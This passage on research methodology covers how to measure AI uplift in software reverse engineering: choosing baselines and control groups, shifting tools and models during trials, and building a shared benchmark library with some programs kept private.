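A human time also depends on the tools available when the researchers measured it. Suppose a job took ten hours with the tools of 2016, takes five with current tools that don't use AI, and takes two with AI. The speed-up from AI is then a factor of 2.5. Comparing the AI time with the 2016 time gives a factor of five, because it also includes the factor of two from better decompilers and deobfuscators. Such improvements can be large. In Yakdan's experiment, a decompiler with more readable output and no language model nearly tripled the students' passes.

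Fivefold correctly describes an attacker's total progress since 2016. To measure the effect of adding AI today, a study needs a control group with today's other tools. Deciding which tools belong in that group will become harder as vendors build language models into ordinary decompilers. A study that compared the latest agent with a standard decompiler already using an older model would measure the benefit of the newer AI, not the benefit of AI in general.

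People who have run trials of AI assistance report similar problems. The 16 interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described shifting baselines, participants whose skill with AI kept changing, and models that changed during a study. Proposed remedies include shared libraries of tasks, common rules for control groups and access to fixed versions of models. Even with a fixed version, a result can be out of date by the time it is published. For example, four new frontier models launched during a single biology trial (METR, 2026).

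A shared library for reverse engineering could include the source code, several protected versions and an automatic test for each program. Researchers could then run new agents on it cheaply and repeat the human control sessions only when the ordinary tools have changed enough to affect human times. They would need to keep some programs private, because a model trained on the source code may recognise a program that people have to work out.
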